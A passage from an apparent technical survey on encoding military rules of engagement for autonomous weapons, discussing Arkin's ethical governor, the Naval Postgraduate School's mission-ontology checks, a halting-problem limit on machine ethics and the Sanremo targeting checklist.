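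The nearest published equivalent is in the Sanremo Handbook. The handbook, by Cole and colleagues, describes narrative guidance from political leaders on their aims and objectives. This guidance is meant to let commanders respond appropriately as a situation develops, and it may change with the policy or the mission. The tactical directives in Afghanistan worked similarly, although they came from military commanders. General Petraeus's directive provided "guidance and intent for the use of force", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross.

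A policy indicator could be a single code that a machine could read easily, but it is less clear what the machine should do next. Suppose the code meant "avoid escalation" and a profile contained 421. The code would not cancel 421, or the Council would have withdrawn the measure. It might mean that a unit should try a warning first, wait longer, or attack only if the threat is serious, and a captain would weigh these options. A programmer would have to turn the code into definite thresholds, and so would be making policy that the Council had left to the captain.

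### What the number leaves out

A ship that received only the message "421 in force" would lack the definitions, the purpose, the emphasis and any indication of when not to act.

Changing a term's definition can change whom a permission covers without changing the permission's number. In January 2009, according to a press report in the ICRC's casebook, NATO's commander, General Craddock, issued guidance that drug traffickers were inextricably linked to the opposing forces and that troops could therefore attack them. The two subordinate commanders who received it considered it illegitimate. A program with a field for "opposing forces" would have accepted the longer list without checking whether the addition was legitimate.

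The purpose of 421 matters when an attack would be permissible but pointless. One French commander explained that shooting a lookout would achieve little, because someone else would replace him the next day. If 421 is meant to protect the force, that is a reason to move the convoy instead. The measure's text gives no purpose, so a program could not take this into account.

The 2009 directives told commanders to give more weight to civilian lives, and to the resentment each death caused, when using powers they already had. In AINonline's *ISAF Adopts UK Air Rules* (2009), an RAF squadron commander described the British version of this attitude, in which crews asked themselves whether they *should* drop a bomb rather than whether they could.

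Discretion not to act is the hardest to see in a profile, because it consists of leaving permissions unused. One commander told Gaston that his troops occasionally saw a child plant a bomb and run away. He classed this as hostile intent, so they could have fired, but they would not have done so because killing a child from the next village would cause anger. Military analysts told RFE/RL that ISAF's rules could have allowed Norwegian troops to fire on protesters earlier than they reportedly did. A system that fired whenever its rules allowed would have got both cases wrong.

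### Encoding one indicator

Someone can encode the annexes too, since much of what they contain is ordinary data. A file could store each nation's meaning of "imminent", the status of 421 on a given date, the definition of "forces" and the list of indicators. The statement that no checklist is conclusive does not prevent this, because defeasible rules allow for exceptions.

The Handbook's indicator "passing targeting information" makes a fair test. Suppose that the system knows for certain that a man on a hill is telling someone by phone where a patrol is. In the notation of the U-turn example, with a plain ⇒ for a conclusion about facts:

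```
i1:   SendsPosition                        ⇒   Intention
i2:   SendsPosition, WarnsFamily           ⇒  ¬Intention
i2 > i1
421:  Capability, Intention, ¬Imminent     ⇒P  Attack
```

The second line covers a shepherd who phones home to tell his children to stay indoors. The scheme can also use patterns of behavior. During a British operation in 2009, a man with a phone appeared on a hill every time the troops came under fire and disappeared when the shooting died down. Leaflets had warned civilians to leave the area. The troops asked for permission, and a sniper shot him. A program could count how often he appeared during attacks, check whether civilians had received a warning, and present the same evidence to the person who gave permission.

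The fourth line is harder to complete. MC 362/1 requires capability as well as intention, and a lookout with a phone cannot hurt anyone without whoever has the mortar. If the program requires the same person to meet both conditions, a lookout never meets the definition. If it combines the conditions across a group, somebody has to decide who belongs to the group, and whether that includes a boy whom fighters have forced to keep watch. The published definition does not settle this. The drafters could settle it, but they would be making a new rule about whom soldiers may kill, and that ought to go back to the Council.

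The list of exceptions also has no natural end. After the shepherd and the boy, the drafters might think of an off-duty policeman reporting to his station, but they will miss others. Opponents will learn the rules too. Soldiers told Gaston that Taliban fighters had learned many contingents would not shoot an unarmed man, so the fighters fired and then dropped their weapons. A German lawyer thought troops might more readily treat such behaviour as hostile intent once it became a recognisable pattern. Software would keep applying the old rule until someone changed it.

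An indicator that is much easier to observe can still mislead. The Handbook lists illuminating a force with radar as a possible sign of hostile intent. A few lines later, it lists illuminating the other side with fire-control radar, which guides weapons, among the measures a force can take to find out what the other side intends. A human captain may realise that a ship doing this is only testing intent. If two ships both carried the lists as code, the first could test the second with its radar, and the second would record a sign of hostile intent and test the first in return, leaving each with evidence against the other that came entirely from following the annex.

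## Arkin's ethical governor: rules of engagement as a filter on lethal action

NATO wrote measure 421 for officers, who can guess that an intruding pilot is defecting or decide not to shoot a child. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to put such rules into an armed robot, and the US Army Research Office funded a three-year project on how to do it. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes an artificial "conscience" that limits the robot's actions according to the laws of war, ROE and other requirements.

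Arkin set out the design in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and in its conclusion called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). The design combined a filter on the robot's proposed actions, ethical limits inside the controller, a way for the robot to change its behaviour after a wrongful act, and advice to operators about their responsibility. The filter, which Arkin called the ethical governor, enforces ROE from outside the controller, and by 2009 his group had a prototype running in simulation.

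### From a proposed attack to a decision

The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out, so every lethal command has to pass through it:

1. The controller proposes an attack.
2. An evidence generator turns sensor data and mission data into statements such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It does this afresh for every proposal.
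3. The governor fetches the active constraints from two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, and a change to it needs permission from two people. Short-term memory holds the ROE for the current mission.
4. An interpreter tests the prohibitions. If any of them applies, the governor blocks the attack.
5. If none applies, the interpreter looks for a constraint that requires the attack. If it finds none, the governor blocks the attack.
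6. If it finds one, another module searches for a weapon and a release position that would do an acceptable amount of harm. If there is no such combination, the governor blocks the attack.

When the governor blocks lethal action, the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports the reason so that the robot's planner or commander can try something else. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

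Arkin's formal requirement is that a response ρ must never belong to the set of unethical lethal responses. The governor replaces any response that does belong to it with a null response, which means doing nothing lethal. With F for the conditions of the active prohibitions and O for those of the active obligations, the working test comes to this:

```
fire(ρ)  =    preconditions
            ∧ ¬(F1 ∨ F2 ∨ … ∨ Fm)     no prohibition applies
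            ∧  (O1 ∨ O2 ∨ … ∨ On)     at least one obligation applies
            ∧  proportionate(ρ)
```

The preconditions for lethal action are that the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, somebody has assumed responsibility, and the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.

The governor therefore meets two of the five needs listed at the start of this survey of catalogues. Its default is restrictive, like NATO's, because an empty list of obligations makes the third line false. As in Cedar, one prohibition overrides any number of obligations. An exception like the U-turn sign has to be written into the prohibition's own formula.

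### A format without permissions

A constraint in this design is either a prohibition or an obligation. There is no type for a permission, although nearly all the published NATO measures on the use of force are permissions. The middle column below shows a constraint from the prototype, and the right-hand one shows how someone might enter NATO's measure 422, on hostile acts:

| Field | Prototype's landmark constraint | Measure 422 |
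|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Obligation, for want of anything closer |
| Origin | Laws of war | Rules of engagement |
| Active | Yes | Yes, once the ROEIMPL message arrives |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition | Attack on those behind a hostile act |
| Full description | Ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science | Text of 422, with the annex's definition of a hostile act |
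| Classification | None shown | Military necessity, perhaps |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark | TargetDiscriminated AND (CommitsHostileAct OR ContributesDirectly) |

("Discriminated" means identified as a legitimate kind of target. The classification only sets the order in which the governor applies constraints.)

Entering 422 as an obligation is harmless as long as the governor is only a filter, because the controller need not propose an attack and the obligation only lets a proposed one through. But Arkin's group also meant other parts of the robot to be able to query the two databases. A planner that used them to choose actions would treat 422 as an instruction to attack everyone the Council had only allowed the force to attack. Someone encoding the rules who took the word "obligation" literally would leave 422 out, and the robot would never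 fire on the basis of that rule. The format needs a third type, for permissions, to avoid both errors.

It also needs somewhere to put the measure's full identifier and the values of any blanks. The encoder could write these into the full description, but the interpreter does not use that field.

The "active" field holds only yes or no, which is not enough to represent a retained or dormant measure. Arkin's design also uses the field for operator overrides. The same flag therefore lets an operator narrow the profile by switching off 422, which commanders may do, or exceed what the Council authorised by switching off a prohibition that came from ROE.

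A single obligation is enough to permit fire, so 20C in the Sanremo profile would again allow the disabling fire that 24B reserves to a commander, unless someone had encoded that reservation as a prohibition.

The landmark constraint is also faulty because its formula is broader than its description. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, while the formula forbids attacks on any identified target *near* cultural property, and the constraint gives no distance for "near". The broader rule may be wise, since bombs damage their surroundings, but an operator who read only the description would not know why the robot had refused to shoot at soldiers beside a church.

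### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's group tested the prototype in MissionLab, their simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a fixed route to hunt enemy soldiers, tanks and small convoys. It could attack only inside two kill zones, one containing a cemetery and the other a hospital and an apartment building. The group set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that there would be attacks for the governor to block.

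In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in the cemetery. They are in the kill zone, so the ROE constraint against attacks outside the mission's boundaries does not apply. However, the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so both conditions of the landmark formula are true. The governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible. That constraint derives from the laws of war, so the ROE played no part in the refusal. The test shows that the code applies a two-part formula correctly when its evidence already includes both parts.

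The other scenario is more demanding. An enemy convoy has stopped with the hospital to its west, the apartment building to its north and a taxi to its south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and an obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", does. The governor then has to choose a weapon, using figures that the group had made up:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of structural damage |
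|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The search starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release positions. It rejects any position that would violate a prohibition, such as one that puts the hospital inside the area of structural damage. From the rest, it picks the one with the least "carnage", an estimate of casualties and damage to buildings. It tries a less effective weapon only if that position is still too harmful. In the test, it chose a GBU-12 and a release position that would damage neither building but might kill people in the taxi.

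So the governor does more than filter attacks, because it can also change how the robot carries them out. The search order also sets a policy that nobody wrote as a rule. Once the program found an acceptable position for the bomb, it never compared the bomb with the missile. On these figures, the missile would probably have spared the taxi but would also have been much less likely to stop the convoy. A profile that allowed only minimum force might need the search to start with the weakest weapon, and a constraint has no field for the search order.

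The hospital's protection appears to depend on the smallest of the bomb's three circles. If so, a strike 600 feet from a hospital would satisfy the prohibition, although the patients would be far inside the radius of harm to civilians. The search would count them only as possible casualties.

### What the prototype was given

The convoy test used a table to set "acceptable" harm. Each target had a military necessity from 1 to 5, and the table allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The targets in both scenarios were at level 2. Arkin's group called that level relatively low when they set up the mission and moderate when they explained the result, a small sign that the levels are loosely defined.

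The group called the table's values purely hypothetical, and they were right to leave real ones to somebody else. But the law calls for a judgement about each attack, and the table replaces that judgement with an exchange rate that a person has fixed beforehand. At level 5 it sets no upper limit, and the law does. When Nallur wrote in 2020 that no governor could make the inference about proportionality, the prototype was no counterexample, because it looks the answer up. (Other researchers have since tried to write the legal test itself in logic.)

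The group also supplied most of the other inputs, including the boundaries of the kill zones, the positions of the landmarks, the weapons' effects and the necessity of the targets. Most importantly, the prototype assumed that the robot could identify what it was looking at. In the design, the sensors provide a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a degree of certainty, λ. The robot compares λ with a threshold, τ, that people set for each class before the mission. The group intended to refine λ with better intelligence from a military network but had not yet chosen a method.

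Critics of autonomous weapons have focused on this gap. Arkin's group acknowledged it, calling accurate identification a major assumption, but believed it would ultimately be possible despite the fog of war. They described the governor's role as acting ethically on such information once other systems could produce it. If a robot's certainty about a target was too low, it could also try tactics to raise it before requesting permission to fire. Arkin compares robots with people, and hopes for robots that "can perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions".

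Dividing the engineering this way is reasonable, and software has become far better at recognising vehicles and people since 2009. For ROE, though, the reply covers only part of the difficulty. Software can learn to recognise an "enemy tank" from camera images, but it cannot learn "contributes directly to a hostile act" that way. Being 95 per cent certain that the phrase applies means little if two allies would apply it differently.

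A high certainty threshold can also make the robot less cautious. Requiring near-certainty before it treats someone as a combatant is cautious, but requiring the same before it treats a building as a hospital is reckless, because the prohibition doesn't apply until then. Missing data has the same effect. If nobody has marked a cemetery on the map and the interpreter treats missing statements as false, the governor will let the drone attack a funeral there. Cedar has the same problem with prohibitions it cannot evaluate. A safer governor would require positive evidence that no protected site was nearby, though it would also block more attacks.

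### Refusal and responsibility

The Mobile Robot Lab at Georgia Tech studied the operator's responsibility for lethal force as well as the robot's architecture. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype that advises operators on this responsibility before a mission. The governor allows lethal force only while somebody has assumed responsibility, and each constraint includes a plain-language description partly so that the prototype can display it.

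The same project surveyed roboticists, policymakers, soldiers and the general public about lethal robots. Arkin reports that 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it found unethical, and 66 per cent wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers. But 56 per cent rejected autonomous robots taking human life in open warfare and covert operations. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the sample is unlikely to have exaggerated the public's unease.

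Refusing to fire keeps a robot within NATO's rules, because they set an upper limit on force. It works less well for self-defence, since soldiers under attack may call on the drone for help that no numbered measure covers. Self-defence would therefore have to be one of the governor's "obligations", defined separately for each nation, and in some countries it could not be switched off.

### A choice that no program can always get right

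Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a robot would inevitably get some moral choices wrong, even with perfect sensors and agreed legal definitions. They start from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one group of people or another, and alter it to remove the usual excuses for a wrong choice. In one version, you shoot a villainess at a railway switch who was about to repent. In another, the switch was too rusty for her to move. A human would also fail in these cases, for lack of information.

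In the last version the robot has all the information. The villainess, now apparently reformed, has written new software to control the switch, and she hands over the source code. The robot must let her go if the software never sends a trolley onto a track where people are working, and must detain her if any input would make it do so. There is a right answer, and the code determines it. The proof that no program can always find it relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops:

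1. Suppose that a program H could always tell whether any program stops on any input.
2. Write a program D that takes a program B and asks H whether B stops when given its own text. If H answers yes, D runs for ever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If D stops, H must have answered no, which was wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have answered yes, which was also wrong. So H cannot exist.
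4. Now take any program B and any input y. Write switch software that, for an input of n bits, runs B on y for n steps and endangers the workers only if B has stopped by then.
5. This software is dangerous exactly when B stops on y. A robot that could always judge it correctly could do what H does, so there is no such robot.

The switch software in step 4 always runs in time roughly proportional to n, so knowing that the code is fast does not help the robot. In the military version, terrorists have reprogrammed some convoys of self-driving cars to crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, read the autopilot's code, and must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious.

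A computer can always evaluate the governor's formulas, because they join a finite number of true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". The theorem therefore does not apply to the governor's own reasoning. The undecidable part would be the claim "this autopilot is malicious", which another module has to supply as evidence.

The drone can avoid ever destroying a harmless convoy if its governor withholds fire until a search shows that the convoy is dangerous. A program can try one input after another, and if the autopilot is malicious, the program will eventually find an input that triggers the crash. But it might find that input long after the crash has happened, and no program can confirm in every case that no such input exists.

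The strength of the argument against Arkin therefore depends on what the machine is required to do. His formal condition is that no unethical lethal response gets through, which the machine can always satisfy by doing nothing. Englert and colleagues require the right choice every time, including the choice to fire, and the theorem shows that no machine can guarantee this. A permission in a ROE profile does not impose that requirement, since forces remain free to hold back, but an order to stop every malicious convoy would.

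Englert and colleagues concede that such cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human guard could do better. They worry more that governments might use the theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as a mathematically unavoidable exception. They would prefer that nobody developed lethal autonomous weapons. Failing that, they want manufacturers to supply a specification, a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it, and digitally signed logs. Demanding a proof is consistent with their theorem, because checking an existing proof is much easier than judging arbitrary code.

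### After the prototype

Arkin turned the work into a book in 2009 and was still presenting it to a defence-industry audience in August 2014, in slides titled *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014). *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, posted in 2016) extends the question beyond war to elder care, robot nannies and other service robots, and discusses enforcement alongside moral emotions, trust and deception. Nallur was still using the word "governor" in 2020. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School moved much of the checking to before the mission, when there is still time to consult someone.

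The governor's core logic is now common in ordinary software. Cedar works similarly and has the permission type that Arkin's format lacks. A team rebuilding the governor in 2026 could mostly use existing software for the constraint databases and the interpreter. The team would still have to find out whether the men in the cemetery were soldiers, and somebody would still have to decide how many deaths among people in taxis to accept in an attack on a convoy.

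## Naval Postgraduate School: checking a mission before launch

Arkin's governor decides only when the robot proposes an attack, and by then the robot may be out of contact with anyone who could correct a mistake. The Ethical Control project at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, does much of its checking before the vehicle leaves. Planners write the vehicle's orders in a form that both officers and software can read, and programs then test the orders for gaps and contradictions.

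The project's two main parts are the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a vocabulary for writing missions as structured text, and the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and how they relate. The ontology uses the web standards RDF, which stores facts as three-part statements such as "this mission includes that goal", and OWL, which adds rules that let a program draw conclusions from those statements. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a joint report with the weapons manufacturer Raytheon, describes how to write a mission, validate it against the ontology, and then run it in simulation.

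### From rules to a fixed plan

The team's first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, went to sea in the mid-1990s with an onboard computer that reasoned from rules in Prolog, a language for logical inference. Phoenix worked well, but the team concluded that nobody could prove, in general, that a mission controlled this way was correct. For the next vehicle, Aries, the team used a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of steps and fixed conditions for moving between them. This let them check a mission by going through every possible outcome.

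An ROE profile is more like Phoenix's program, because it consists of general rules that somebody has to apply to each situation. In the Ethical Control scheme, a planner applies the rules beforehand and gives the vehicle a finite plan. The profile limits what the plan can contain, and the vehicle never has to reason from the profile.

### A mission with 18 possible runs

Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, a set of conference slides, gives a short mission for an underwater vehicle:

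| Goal | Task | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2 | Take an environmental sample in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3 | Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4 | Rendezvous in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5 | Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

In AVCL, the first row looks like this:

```
<Goal area="A" id="goal1">
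  <Search nextOnSuccess="goal2" nextOnFailure="goal3"/>
</Goal>
```

Ordinary XML software can check the format, but not whether the mission makes sense as a whole, which is the ontology's job.

The mission has no loops, so a planner can count its possible runs by working backwards. There are 2 from goal 5, 4 from goal 4 and 8 from goal 3. Goal 2 has 10, because success leads to the 8 runs from goal 3 and failure to the 2 from goal 5. Goal 1 has 18, the 10 from goal 2 plus the 8 from goal 3. A person could rehearse all 18 at a desk by typing in an outcome for each goal.

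The scheme also has a third outcome, an exception. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) lists several possible meanings: completing the task would be unethical in the current environment, time has run out, or it is impossible to tell whether the task succeeded or failed. Suppose the planner adds a constraint to stay 1,000 metres from shipping lanes. If the vehicle is about to break that constraint while searching area A, it takes the exception branch, which might lead straight to the rendezvous in goal 4. With three outcomes per goal and at most five goals in a run, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 possible runs, still few enough for a program to test them all.

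The third branch lets a planner send a vehicle to a safer goal when the vehicle cannot settle a question, whereas Cedar ignores a prohibition it cannot evaluate. But the same branch also covers situations that a commander would handle in different ways. A vehicle whose permission to fire has expired might ask for a new one, while a vehicle that finds a hospital beside its target should abandon the attack. The planner would need to add further goals after the exception to separate these two cases.

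### Looking for a missing constraint

The project's software converts AVCL missions into RDF. With the shipping-lane constraint, part of the mission would become, in simplified form:

```
mission       startsWith        goal1
goal1         nextOnSuccess     goal2
goal1         nextOnFailure     goal3
goal1         nextOnException   goal4
avoid-lanes   appliesTo         goal1
vehicle       canIdentify       avoid-lanes
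```

The last line records that the vehicle can detect when it is about to break the constraint. The ontology requires a mission to start with exactly one goal, and a vehicle can perform the mission only if it can achieve every goal and identify every constraint. A vehicle that could not determine its distance from the lanes would be unsuitable. Brutzman marks the two rules about vehicles as impossible to express in description logic, the family of logics behind OWL, so that check also needs other software.

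The rules do not require a mission to have any constraints. A plan to find a ship and sink it, with no mention of permission, could therefore be valid. Planners can look for such omissions with SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF. Brutzman lists queries that return a mission's first goal and its branches. These help a reviewer follow the plan, but they do not report a missing constraint. A query that did might look like this, again simplified:

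```
SELECT ?goal WHERE {
  ?mission  includes  ?goal .
  ?goal     type      Attack .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?c  appliesTo  ?goal .
    ?c  type       HumanPermission .
  }
}
```

The query returns every attack that has no human-permission constraint. Someone would have to add HumanPermission to the ontology, because the main concepts Brutzman and colleagues list in the 2020 report include constraints and vehicles but not the people who give authority.

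The query also relies on the planner's labels. AVCL has a separate goal, MarkTarget, for making an object visible, for example with a laser or smoke. If the vehicle marks a boat so that an aircraft can bomb it, the query returns nothing, because the vehicle's own mission contains no attack.

An OWL rule in the ontology saying that every attack needs human permission would not catch an attack that lacked it. OWL assumes that a file may be incomplete, so a program applying the rule to an attack with no recorded permission would infer that a permission existed somewhere and report no error. Under NATO's catalogue and the Sanremo Handbook, by contrast, authority that is not stated is generally not given. OWL also lets one thing have two names, so if a planner entered two starting goals by mistake, the program might conclude that they were the same goal. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues acknowledged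 both difficulties in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022) and were exploring SHACL, a web standard for checking whether data has the required parts.

### Four naval missions

The 2020 report works through four missions of increasing difficulty:

| Mission | What the vehicle does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Finds the sailor and stays close until rescuers arrive | Order it to keep clear, or take the controls |
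| Lifeboat tracking | Follows a lifeboat beyond the horizon and relays messages | Coordinate the rescue, perhaps with interrupted contact |
| Pirate attack | Finds a merchant ship, warns the pirates and defends the ship if provoked | Confirm who is who, and order lethal force before the vehicle uses it |
| Hospital ship decoy | Responds to a warship's signals coming from a hospital ship | Confirm who is who, and permit lethal force before the vehicle uses it |

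The pirate mission shows most clearly where human permission is needed. The vehicle searches, approaches, warns and, if a commander orders it, attacks. The plan contains loops because the vehicle may need to repeat a step. The team had earlier avoided loops because they make proofs harder, but the 2022 paper allows them if they have time limits. The planner still has to decide which goal comes next when a limit expires. If the vehicle is waiting for permission to attack and nobody replies, the next goal should be something like following the pirates at a distance.

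Planning also raises questions that a profile leaves open. One example in the report is whether a vehicle that is running out of ammunition should fight to the finish or stand in reserve. Both options are within the rules, but planners must choose one before the vehicle leaves.

In the hospital ship mission, an enemy has made the ship appear to emit a warship's signals. The report compares two sets of orders for a swarm of robots. Under the first, the robots react to the signals and attack the ship, which the report calls a war crime. Under the second, they check the signals against other evidence of the ship's identity and need a person's permission to fire. They hold their fire, report the threat and look for whoever is behind it.

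The comparison is a good argument for the permission constraint, but it does not test whether the ontology would reject the first set of orders. The ontology's published rules contain nothing that would do so, and Brutzman lists results of the branch query for both versions. A planner has to think of adding the constraint or run a query like the one above.

The evidence from the checks is more limited than the range of missions suggests. The team had run an eight-phase version of the sailor mission as an interactive simulation, in both Prolog and Lisp. The 2020 report refers to simulated evidence of correctness for all four missions, but the same section calls for demonstrations of the method on all of them, including validation with the ontology. The team left automatic testing of every possible run of every mission to future work.

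The report records gaps in the vocabulary. Planners had to use SampleEnvironment, a goal for collecting samples, when they wanted a vehicle to scan for ships. Another goal, MonitorTransmissions, did not distinguish sending from receiving. Trying to write real orders in a new language exposes gaps like these, which are useful to find. The report does not describe a check that caught an unlawful or contradictory order.

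### Entering a ROE profile

According to Brutzman and colleagues, a ROE requirement can enter a mission as a test of a goal's success or failure, an authority set in advance, a time limit or a constraint such as a safe zone. Measure 24B from the Sanremo profile, on disabling fire, shows how far this goes:

| Field in the 24B record | Possible place in a mission | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Action: disabling fire | Type of goal | Poor, because AVCL's Attack goal aims to destroy an enemy |
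| Area | The goal's operating area | Good |
| Purpose: compel compliance | Condition for starting or ending the goal | Depends on a judgement during the mission |
| Effect: permit | None | Goals are tasks, and constraints are limits |
| Status: retained by a named commander | Constraint that requires permission | Partial, without a class for the commander |
| Number, catalogue and source message | Description | Text only |

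The first row is mainly a matter of vocabulary. The slides define 12 types of goal, none of them for warning shots, disabling fire or boarding, and say the team expects to add more.

The lack of a place to record permissions is more of a problem. The planner uses 24B when deciding whether to include a goal, but the plan doesn't record that the goal depends on it. If headquarters later withdraws 24B, nobody can query the missions to find which ones relied on it. Adding a relation such as "authorisedBy" between goals and measures would fix that. It would also let a program flag any use of force that no measure authorised, although self-defence would need its own entry.

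Measure 31C, on identifying targets, fits much better. The ontology has a class for vehicle features and a relation linking each feature to the constraints it can test. If the measure requires IFF, a vehicle without that equipment would fail the check in harbour. If a governor applied the same rule, the problem might appear only at sea, when the governor rejected every target.

For a term such as "hostile intent", the ontology can hold a constraint with that name and a statement that the vehicle can identify hostile intent, but the statement is only someone's assertion. If the planner can't honestly make it, the mission fails the check until the planner adds a point where the vehicle asks a person. Used this way, validation sorts the terms in a profile into those the vehicle can decide and those it has to refer to a person, but it does not help that person decide.

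Profiles can also change during a mission. A mission might pass every check before launch, then lose one of its permissions while the vehicle is out of contact. The project plans for such gaps in communication, so each permission in the plan needs an expiry time. The report mentions "time-outs for delegation" without explaining them. They could mean that the vehicle loses authority when the time runs out, which would restrict it further, or that it gains authority to fire if nobody has answered by then.

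The report recommends digital signatures, which would let the vehicle confirm who sent an order, and a shared ledger of messages, which would let investigators see whether an order was missing. For a retained measure such as 24B, the signature would also prove who had released it. But a valid signature would not show that an order was still in force.

### Who answers for the mission

The team's case for this approach rests on human responsibility. Brutzman and colleagues argued in 2017 that mission orders, like written military orders, should be understandable to qualified people who are not computer professionals, so that one person can take legal and moral responsibility for them. The 2020 report adds a practical test, which is that an officer should be able to approve the mission and say that their own team could carry it out. If the officer can't, the orders need more work, whoever will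 receive them.

This is a strong argument against giving a vehicle a large rule base and hoping that the right behaviour follows. An officer can follow the 18 runs of the search mission much more easily than the consequences of a hundred interacting rules. The report also rejects machine learning for following ROE, while accepting it for classifying what sensors detect. (That judgement predates today's language models, which can at least read the rules.)

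The report allows people to authorise critical steps towards lethal force either during the mission or in advance. A commander could approve an attack on pirates before launch, and the query for missing permission would not flag the plan, even though no person had seen the boats. To distinguish this from approval given during the mission, the record needs to include when the commander gave permission and what they knew at the time.

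### When a valid plan goes wrong

A vehicle can follow a valid plan and still do something its commander has forbidden. In the 2022 paper, Brutzman and colleagues explain that the conditions for a goal's success and the signs that a constraint is about to be broken lie outside the model, in text and diagrams for developers and commanders. They also assume that the robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach. The guarantee therefore has this form:

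```
if    the plan handles every exception correctly
and   the vehicle recognises every imminent breach in time
then  no run of the mission breaks a constraint
```

Checking before launch can establish the first condition, but the second depends on the vehicle's sensors and software at sea. A vehicle that mistakes a fishing boat for a pirate boat may follow its plan perfectly and still attack the wrong people. The vehicle therefore also needs enforcement during the mission, as Arkin's system does, but that enforcement is prone to the same identification errors.

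The 2020 report proposes qualifying vehicles much as navies qualify sailors. Testers would run the real hardware and software in a simulated environment, including scenarios designed to provoke a breach. Each version of a vehicle would have its own record of results. These tests could show how often a vehicle recognises a breach in the situations the testers thought of, which is better evidence than a planner's assertion.

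They would also have to cover opposite kinds of deception. The hospital ship is a protected vessel that looks hostile, so waiting for a person's permission prevents a disaster. The report also mentions the 2000 attack on the USS *Cole* in Yemen, in which suicide bombers approached in a disguised small boat. According to the report, the ship's ROE hindered the crew's response. A vehicle guarding the *Cole* under the hospital ship orders might have identified the boat as harmless, or might still have been waiting for permission when the boat exploded.

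## The law of targeting written as logic

Planners at the Naval Postgraduate School add constraints to a mission once they know what the law allows. Determining what the law allows is a separate task, which military lawyers already break into steps. The Sanremo Handbook's model checklist for attacks has eleven steps. The first ten are yes-or-no questions with an instruction for each answer, and the eleventh is permission to attack, so the checklist appears simple enough for a programmer to copy directly into code.

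### The checklist

| Step | Question, in outline | What answering it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do ROE or orders give authority for the attack? | Lookup |
| 2 | Is the target on a no-strike or restricted list? | Lookup |
| 3 | Does it make an effective contribution to enemy military action? | Judgement |
| 4 | Would destroying or neutralising it now offer a definite military advantage? | Judgement |
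| 5 | Is harm to civilians or civilian objects likely? | Estimate |
| 6 | Do the targeting directive and ROE permit such harm? | Lookup |
| 7 | Would another target give the same advantage with less risk? | Estimate and judgement |
| 8 | Has the attacker taken all feasible precautions? | Judgement |
| 9 | Has the attacker given a warning, where circumstances permit? | Lookup and judgement |
| 10 | Would the harm be excessive in relation to the advantage? | Judgement |

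A database alone can resolve steps 1, 2 and 6 of the ten, but it can resolve step 1 only when the measure's terms are easy to evaluate. Under measure 421, for example, someone first has to recognise hostile intent.

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the whole checklist fits into one formula:

```
attack permitted  =  authority ∧ ¬listed ∧ contribution ∧ advantage
                     ∧ ( ¬harm likely
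                         ∨ ( harm allowed ∧ ¬better target ∧ precautions
                             ∧ warning ∧ ¬excessive ) )
```

The formula is easy to compute once the answers are known, but the instructions attached to them rely on the reader's judgment. Step 9 covers warnings "where circumstances permit", yet the instruction for "no" is to issue a warning. A program that followed this instruction would warn the enemy even in a surprise attack, where a warning would defeat the purpose. The step needs a third answer, "not required".

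Step 7 has a similar gap. If there is a less risky target, the planner goes back to step 1 with that one. If the ROE do not permit an attack on it, the result is "do not attack", and no instruction leads back to the first target. A planner would realise that the alternative was never available, but a program would stop.

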